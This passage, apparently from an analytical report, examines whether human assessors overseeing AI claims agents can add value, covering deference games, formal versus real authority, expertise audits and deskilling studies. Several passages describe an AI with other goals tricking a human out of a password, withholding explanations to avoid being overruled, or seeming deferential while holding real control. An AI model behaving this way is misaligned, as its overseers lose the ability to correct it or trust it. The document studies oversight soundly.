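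They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer that any request concerns modern code, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, the best the pair can achieve. The assistant should therefore act without asking her half the time, even though she has private knowledge that matters to the decision, never makes a mistake, and shares the same payoff as the assistant.

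Garber and colleagues call a player's information redundant if it reveals nothing relevant beyond what the other player already has. If the AI's information is redundant, there is an optimal policy in which the AI always defers, and if the human's is redundant, there is one in which the AI never defers (Proposition 4.3). A similar result holds when the two can communicate (Corollary 5.6). If the human can tell the AI everything she has observed, there is an optimal policy in which the AI never defers, and if the AI can tell her everything it has observed, there is one in which it always defers.

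In the file example, full disclosure in either direction lets the pair run the code only when it works, for a payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. The insurer could therefore have the agents tell the assessors everything relevant, instead of the reverse, and get the same result while keeping the decision with people. This is difficult in practice because an agent may have drawn on thousands of documents, which an assessor cannot absorb in ten minutes.

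Between these extremes, Proposition 4.11 shows that an AI that knows less can, counterintuitively, ask less. The proof uses an example in which an AI assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, at some risk of adding new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
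|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| **Expert** | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can distinguish all three levels should go ahead when there are many bugs, since everyone then wants its help, and ask otherwise. It asks in two-thirds of cases, and the expected payoff is 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", its best policy is to go ahead in both cases and ask only when there are few. It then asks in one-third of cases, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3 because it can no longer recognise one of the situations in which it needed to ask her.

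Garber and colleagues also constructed a game in which the AI defers less when the human can tell it less, and another in which it defers less when the human is better informed. These games show that withholding information from an AI doesn't always make it ask more often, though Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

Withholding information can also make the outcome worse. By Theorem 4.7, giving either player more information never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together. In the file example, the human's silence about her operating system lowers that payoff from 2 to 7/4. The theorem assumes that both players make the best use of what they know, but real people often don't. In a child-protection trial, for example, narrowing the algorithm's inputs may have helped. Garber and colleagues relax the assumption by considering a human who ignores what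 the AI's request reveals. Giving her more information can then make the outcome worse, but giving the AI more still can't, as long as it responds to her in the best way.

### What the models leave out

Neither version of the game counts the time an assessor spends answering. If ten minutes of that time sets the company back by 1 on the scale of the earlier example, an agent with 95% accuracy should stop asking, because even a perfect answer adds only 0.5. The games also last a single round, so they leave out what the AI learns from each answer and how it might use that later.

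Neth also questions what the original proof assumes about the AI. The proof relies on a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation, which holds for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid free information, because evidence can mislead. Perfect updating is also computationally intractable, so a real system will at best approximate it.

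The assumption of shared goals matters most. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is trying to maximise the human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. An AI with some other goal has no use for an assessor's knowledge of what is good for the company. If it needed a fact only she had, such as a password, it would have a reason to trick her into revealing it or to offer her something for it. Having the password may give her bargaining power, but it doesn't make the AI leave decisions to her.

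Other approaches are meant to produce deference without relying on what people know. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utility functions that guarantee deference in an adapted version of the partially observable game. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by Christiano to reward deference in training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, which might make deference a stable habit. If either approach works, the agents will defer even to an assessor who has no secrets, but if neither does, her secrets are unlikely to be enough to make them defer.

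### Formal and real authority

In the cases discussed so far, the AI decides whether to ask. In most organisations, however, people keep the right to decide and the AI only recommends. Economists have studied the same arrangement between managers and their staff. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can have formal authority without real authority.

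In their model a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one, and his superior may investigate too. If she becomes informed, she picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because some of the alternatives are disastrous and she can't tell which. His favourite project is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how closely their interests match. If she is informed with probability E and he with probability e, her expected benefit, before the cost of her effort, is

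E · B + (1 − E) · e · αB.

The twelve assessors can properly read about 6% of the claims, so E is roughly 0.06. If the agents are always informed, the company gets about 91% of the possible benefit when the agents' preferred decisions are worth 90% as much to it as the company's own choices, and 53% when they are worth 50% as much. The result depends almost entirely on how well the agents' aims match the company's, because the assessors' right to overrule them adds only a few percentage points.

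The file-deletion game also has a solution in which the human keeps formal authority but the assistant holds real authority. Once she has told the assistant which version she runs, it can ask permission whenever it knows the code will work and switch itself off whenever it knows the code won't. She always says yes, and the payoff is 2, the maximum. The assistant would seem very deferential if we counted its requests for permission, even though the human no longer decides anything.

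Aghion and Tirole find that a superior loses real authority when she has too many subordinates or too little time. They also find that some overload helps the organisation, because subordinates investigate less when they expect to be overruled. That benefit may not carry over to AI agents, which have no obvious reason to make less effort when an assessor might reject their work.

Their analysis of communication is more troubling. When their interests diverge enough, a subordinate does better by withholding information that would help his superior investigate, since she might use it to overrule him. An AI agent whose aims differed from the company's would have the same reason not to explain itself, so the company could not rely on it for the full disclosure that would leave decisions with people. The assessors are subordinates too, and a rule they leave out of the manual may likewise protect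 them from being overruled by the company.

An uninformed superior can sometimes still influence what her subordinate does. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of his plausible proposals would harm her, and he can produce evidence she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he has shown that his proposal is not the harmful one. The insurer could likewise tell its agents that an assessor will reject any large payment without proof that the garage exists and did the work. The assessor needs no private knowledge for this, only the power to reject payments and time to check the proof.

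Recent work applies the distinction to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets conditions for substantive human approval, including the ability to ask for further checks. These conditions resemble Sterz and colleagues' causal power and epistemic access. An assessor can meet them using facts the agents also have, provided the company gives her the time and backs her decisions. She needs knowledge the agents lack only if the agents decide whether to ask her.

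## Do people with separate information improve on the machine's decisions?

In the models of deference, the human usually makes perfect use of what she knows. A real assessor may wrongly believe that she can spot a bad claim. Or she may be able to spot one, but still make worse decisions with the agents' advice than the agents make alone. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly in medicine and public services.

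### Testing whether an expert adds anything

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether an expert knows something an algorithm doesn't. The test takes pairs of cases that look the same to the algorithm and checks whether the expert can still tell which of the two will turn out badly. Comparing an assessor's accuracy with the agents' would not settle this, because she could notice a sign of fraud that appears nowhere in the files and still get more claims wrong overall if she is tired or inconsistent.

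In this invented example, the insurer finds six pairs of claims that match on every field the agents can read. An assessor has given a verdict on each claim, and investigators have since established the truth.

| Pair | Assessor's verdicts | Truth | Her errors | Errors if her two verdicts trade places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud, honest | Fraud, honest | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Honest, fraud | Honest, fraud | 0 | 2 |
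| 3 | Fraud, honest | Fraud, honest | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Fraud, honest | Honest, fraud | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Honest, honest | Honest, fraud | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Fraud, honest | Honest, honest | 1 | 1 |

If she relies only on what is in the files, she cannot tell the two claims in a pair apart, so it is luck which claim got which verdict. Swapping her verdicts should then remove errors as often as it adds them. Alur and colleagues flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, count the errors in the reshuffled set, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of reshuffled sets with fewer errors than she made, with ties settled at random. For these six pairs it is about 19%, so she may have been lucky. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, it would be below 0.1%.

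X is the information available to the algorithm, Ŷ is the expert's judgment and Y is the outcome. The null hypothesis is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. If it is rejected, no algorithm trained on X alone can capture everything the expert is using.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors had to decide whom to admit. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts about the patient, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return after being sent home. By that standard, the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught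 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The doctors nevertheless knew something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. For example, a doctor might have learned from talking to a patient that he takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this, and it may not be in the patient's record.

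This result applies to predictions based on nine facts, and a model that read the doctors' notes might account for the blood thinners too. The extra knowledge also made a difference in only 44 of the 1,000 pairs. In the rest, the doctors treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. Even a clear pass shows only that the expert has something to contribute, and someone still has to find a way to combine it with the algorithm's prediction.

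The test lets the company check an assessor's judgment without her having to state her rule. She gives verdicts, and the company compares them with the results of thorough investigations of randomly chosen claims. This addresses one objection to keeping a reserve of unwritten judgment, which is that nobody can test a rule its owner won't state. However, each verdict gives the agents another example from which they could learn her rule.

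### Cases that no algorithm can tell apart

Matching pairs are easy to find when the algorithm sees nine facts, but no two X-rays are identical, and neither are two claims with forty documents each. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that a whole class of algorithms cannot tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every algorithm f in the class,

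|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. Within the group, in other words, no algorithm's predictions rise and fall with the outcome to any useful degree. If the expert's judgments do, a simple formula based on them will beat every algorithm in the class. Alur and colleagues prove that its squared error within the group is lower by at least 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)², give or take 2α.

One study tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using three radiologists and eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapse for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total. Among these patients, the radiologists correctly ruled out a collapse in between 19% and 48% of those who did not have one, but they also missed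 between 7% and 27% of those who did.

A company can identify such cases in advance and send them to people, which uses the assessors' limited time better than having them read claims at random. But if 30% of the insurer's claims were like this, there would be 3,000 a day, about five times as many as twelve assessors can read.

The radiologists and the algorithms worked from the same X-rays, so whatever the radiologists added came from practised skill or unwritten judgment in reading them. The advantage may be partly an illusion, because the study took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, and people with the same training may share the same mistakes. In another of the study's tasks, people did see more than the algorithm. They looked at a photograph of a group that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether it had succeeded, while the algorithm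 worked from 33 features of the photograph. The algorithm was right 72% of the time and the best set of participants 67%, but the participants' guesses still contained information that the algorithm lacked.

### Measuring what the information is worth

An expert can pass these tests and still know very little of value. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, put a figure on the contribution. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker and calculate her expected payoff, R, with different information in front of her. The value of the human's judgment is then

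R(AI prediction and human judgment) − R(AI prediction alone).

In the earlier example of the unusual claim, a perfect assessor's judgment added 0.5 in value to the prediction of an agent with 95% accuracy. This is an upper limit, because real decision-makers will get less out of the same information.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, this time using blood test results as the correct answer so that radiologists were not judging one another's work. The radiologists' reports added information to what each of five AI models provided, and vice versa.

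People can improve their decisions far less than the available information allows. In a deepfake experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged whether videos were genuine. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information that could have improved the decision, and the participants' unaided judgments contained about 15%. After participants saw the AI's predictions, their decisions reflected only about 30%, less than half of what they would have had by copying the AI. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore distinguish a signal's potential value to an ideal decision-maker from its behavioural value, which is how much it improves people's decisions in an experiment. A secret list of dishonest garages, for example, could be very valuable to an ideal decision-maker without improving the decisions people actually make.

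### The child-protection trial

A trial in Colorado came closer than any of these studies to the arrangement that supporters of reserved knowledge have in mind. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) worked with a county's child-protection agency from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through new reports of abuse or neglect and chose about 30% of the families to investigate.

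For some families, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It used several hundred facts, and the most informative were about the household's past contact with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, which the workers had. The workers could also look up nearly everything that went into the score. The agency chose this narrow set of inputs because it made the algorithm easier to build, since the text of new reports never reached the state's servers, and because it reminded workers that their diligence and expertise still mattered.

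Grimon and Mills randomised by household, so a family stayed in the same trial group if someone reported it again. The trial included 4,681 children. Workers recorded that they had looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, a fall of about 0.03 from an average of 0.17 per child. An index of harm that combined six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the others. The share of children in the worst 1% fell by 60%, though Grimon and Mills had not planned that analysis.

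The teams achieved this without following the algorithm. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of those with high scores, but they chose different families. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they did visit, up from 6%. The meeting notes contain more words about time and change, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that, with the score, workers had less to do to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what the caller had just reported. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted more than 15 minutes.

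The evidence that harm fell is decent but not overwhelming. Taken alone, the fall in injuries has a p-value of 0.068. Grimon and Mills chose the six components of the index in advance, but not how to combine them. A simple count of the relevant visits gives p = 0.10.

The trial shows even less about reserved knowledge, because Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score and never varied what went into it. They found that a narrow algorithm helps workers who have information it lacks, which leaves open whether a broader algorithm would have helped them more. If worker and machine both acted ideally, giving the machine more information would never make their best joint result worse, so any benefit from leaving information out must have come through the workers' behaviour. They may plausibly have stayed more alert because they knew that nobody else would weigh the allegation, but the trial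 didn't test this.

No group of families had the algorithm decide for them, because the law requires investigations that a score based on family history might miss. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Workers who had the score did better than the algorithm alone under any realistic assumption about the benefit of an investigation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm alone is also a rather weak comparison, since its designers built the score only to inform a discussion.

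The algorithm was a simple regression, which could not have used a caller's story even if the agency had supplied it. A current language model could, so an agency setting up the same system today could choose whether to give the model the allegation. To learn which is better, it would have to randomise, giving some teams a score that takes the allegation into account and others a score that doesn't.

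### The average pair

Most pairings of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

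The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the pair beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One of the pooled studies found both patterns using the same interface and AI systems that were right 73% of the time on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

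This is bad news for the twelve assessors, because companies hand work over to machines mainly where the machines are better at it, and on those tasks human intervention has tended to make things worse. Like the people in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, the assessors make the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Still, the average doesn't directly measure the value of reserved knowledge, because people in many of these experiments may have had no separate information to contribute. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, complain that some researchers give expert tasks to untrained people recruited online, and that others design experiments in which the person cannot have any information the model lacks. Both choices remove likely ways for a person and a model to do better together than either would alone. Grimon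 and Mills think their result may have differed partly because the social workers had information that only they could use.

### Extra information, badly combined

Radiologists with extra information have not reliably matched the social workers' success. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, both, or neither. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

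The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information when the two overlapped. To see why the overlap matters, suppose the agents put the chance of fraud in an insurance claim at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The garage is on an assessor's private list, and being on it triples the odds of fraud. If the agents know nothing about the garage, the combined odds are 3 to 9, a 25% chance. But if the agents have already learned to distrust this garage from her past refusals, their 10% includes what she knows, and the right answer is still 10%. If she still triples the odds, she counts the same evidence twice.

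If she also gives the agents' estimate too little weight, she may refuse the claim just because the garage is on her list. With the earlier payoffs of +10 for paying an honest claim and −10 for paying a fraudulent one, the company should pay even if the chance of fraud is 25%. So even if her list is accurate and unknown to the agents, using it may lead her to a worse decision than they would have made.

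Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. Radiologists can still use what they know on the cases the hospital sends them.

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tested whether telling people what the machine is missing helps correct the mistakes. They asked 664 people to estimate house prices, showing them eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that used only five of those facts. Some participants were told nothing about the missing facts, some were told once at the start, and some were reminded with every house.

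All three groups beat the model, with estimates averaging about $17,800 closer to the true price. The constant reminders led experienced house-hunters to rely more on a combination of the model's prediction and the missing facts, but did not make estimates significantly more accurate. The single notice made inexperienced participants less accurate. Holstein and colleagues think the reminders added little because everyone had already practised on twelve houses and seen the true prices, so even the group without hints had learned to adjust for what the model lacked. Giving the model the three missing facts would have been a simpler remedy, raising its accuracy from about 70% to 81%.

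### Newer models

Nearly all of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 420 papers. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20.

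The shortfall of 0.35 is larger than the 0.23 in the earlier analysis, but uncertainty in the two figures could account for the difference. Because the analyses also cover different tasks, the comparison doesn't establish that the human contribution has shrunk. It is also weak evidence about the newest models, because Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to run and publish.

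People's contribution will probably shrink where they and AI do the same task. As AI overtakes people at more kinds of work, more pairs will be of the type that did badly in the first meta-analysis. Checking also becomes less likely to help as AI makes fewer mistakes. If the agents settle 99% of claims correctly, an assessor who catches every wrong answer but also overturns slightly more than 1% of the right ones does no good overall.

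OpenAI's figures on human intervention in its agents' research tasks suggest that people were still contributing to longer and less well-defined work in 2026. But the figures don't show whether the people who intervened knew something the agents didn't, or just noticed that an agent was stuck.

OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that its staff had noticed one of its models doing poor work on safety research, and that its automated monitors had mostly missed the problem. This suggests that people who know the work can catch problems that automatic checks overlook, but it doesn't show that they needed knowledge kept from the model.

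### When separate information helps

An assessor's private knowledge can improve the insurer's decisions only if it helps to tell honest claims from fraudulent ones. The assessor's confidence is poor evidence that it does, since intuition is reliable only in some kinds of work. The swap test is better evidence, and it may well show that some rules of thumb that assessors value are worthless.

To add to the agents' estimate, the knowledge also has to be independent of the information they already have. Withheld information starts out independent, but it can stop being so without anyone noticing, as the agents learn from the decisions it has shaped. The company would therefore need to repeat the test from time to time, using the agents' latest estimates as X.

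The assessor has to know that the agents lack the information, or she can't tell when to depart from their advice. Knowledge deliberately held in reserve has an advantage here over knowledge that happens to be missing from the files. The social workers knew that the score left out the allegation. An assessor who has kept a list out of the records likewise knows it isn't there, but she can't easily know what agents that read every email have inferred. It would help if the company showed her which documents the agents relied on for each claim.

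Finally, someone has to give the information the right weight. Regular feedback on how claims turned out may teach assessors to do this, as it seems to have taught the people estimating house prices. Another option is to divide the work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, and only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis tested such a division.

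The company could also use a statistical model to decide how much weight to give the assessors' judgment. In the method that Alur, Raghavan and Shah propose, the model learns from past cases how much weight to give an expert's judgment in each group of cases, and gives it none where it adds nothing. This might be the most accurate way to use the assessors' knowledge for checking. But the assessors would then supply one input among many, and the company would decide how much it counted.

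## Do people keep their judgment when machines do the work?

The insurer can give weight to its assessors' judgment only if they keep it. The twelve assessors used to settle claims all day and now mostly watch AI agents do it, so they may gradually lose the skill that qualified them to supervise. Engineers and psychologists worried about this long before language models existed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

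In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where a computer ran the process and a person stood by. She observed that designers may automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch for trouble and take over when it comes.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only been watching the machines may be a beginner again. She also takes over just when the plant is behaving oddly, so if the next reading looks wrong, she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own clumsy correction caused it.

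Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm may not have that time.

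Even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than its operator, the operator is in a poor position to tell which of those decisions are wrong.

At the insurer, an assessor who settles 48 claims a day herself gets plenty of practice. If she signs off her share of all 10,000 daily claims, about 833, she sees far more claims but gets almost no practice at judging them. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

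### Forgetting, never learning and not looking

Suppose an assessor approves a claim with a repair estimate dated before the garage could have seen the car. She may have forgotten to check dates because she hasn't had to for two years. She may have joined after the agents arrived and never learned to check dates. Or she may know to check dates but not have done so, because the agents are nearly always right.

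Deskilling includes both forgetting a skill and never learning it, though *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the second "never-skilling". It also adds "mis-skilling", in which people learn the machine's mistakes as sound practice. An assessor who didn't look has lost no skill. If the company turned the agents off and told her so, she would probably start checking dates again that morning. A colleague who had forgotten how would need practice, and one who had never learned would need teaching.

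A fall in performance doesn't reveal which of these has happened, and much of the dispute over the evidence is about how to tell.

### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence from people at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others.

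The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

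The drop is large, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were busier or more tired. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

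*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The study had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel wall. The doctors also did not find fewer advanced adenomas per examination, which is hard to explain if they had really lost skill. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because advanced growths are rare and probably easier to spot.

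Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less often than before the AI arrived, which makes the drop harder to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the trials' comparison groups have already become worse at working without it. But something about the patients or the schedule in early 2022 could also have made adenomas harder to find, whether the AI was on or off.

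A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
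|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but it almost disappears after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors still had the skill but weren't looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and in the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

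The Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss, however. Its margin of error allows for a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI hadn't measurably helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Also, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the team behind a three-year Japanese study, reports that detection did not decline and that there was no evidence of deskilling, though doctors may improve over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues, who conducted that study, describe it as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it.

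In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors are reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably finds polyps, they may spend less effort on watching for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This is harmful only if the tool fails and the hospital has kept no one in practice at working without it.

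These results are fairly reassuring about experienced people over a few months or years. But all of these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, and the AI only pointed at things on a screen. The insurer's agents settle whole claims, so its assessors lose much more practice. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. The accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described in 2023 is closer to the insurer. After it dropped its software, it found that its staff could no longer do the task. We can't tell from one firm how common this is, but a company that relies on its staff as a fallback has to worry about it.

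### Learning with the answer at hand

Researchers have better evidence on whether AI keeps people from learning, because they can randomise who gets to use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Half of the group could use an AI assistant that could write all the code, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

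The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI didn't make them significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The AI group did especially badly on debugging, the skill people most need for checking AI-written code.

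How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. Average quiz scores were between 24% and 39% in three of them and between 65% and 86% in the other three, where people did things like ask for explanations or ask only about concepts. But each pattern covers only about four people on average, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. They also took the quiz right after a session of at most 35 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether the gap lasts.

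Fan (2026) reviews similar experiments in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and finds effects on unaided ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, a chatbot raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without it by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm to exam scores. In another trial, with 120 participants, people who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

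On the other side, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who had studied with AI did better on a test without it. The gain was about a quarter of that from a study session alone, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Students who had studied with AI were also more likely to break the rules during the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted doing so reduced the gain from about 0.27 standard deviations to 0.15, while excluding those whom supervisors caught reduced it to 0.24. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures afterwards, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

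Fan argues that the results are mixed because people learn from the parts of the work they do themselves. This explanation fits most of the studies, but no trial in the review randomised how much thinking people did. The trials assigned the tool at random, and people then used it as they liked.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying on AI tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users who were also on the rosters of two elite contests, probably because contests without AI select people who still learn when they practise with it.

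### Trying less hard

Some of the loss in short experiments may come from people trying less hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some of them had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

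That comparison was unfair to the AI group. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment tested everyone before anyone could use the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the other group solved 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

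Most of the remaining harm was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The AI users also chose for themselves how to use it, though these groups had done about equally well beforehand.

The adults who asked the chatbot for answers probably missed some practice and lost the habit of trying. They can't have forgotten fractions in fifteen minutes. Nobody's pay depended on getting answers right, so they had little reason to start trying again, whereas an assessor facing an outage would have a much stronger reason.

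### What fades first, and who notices

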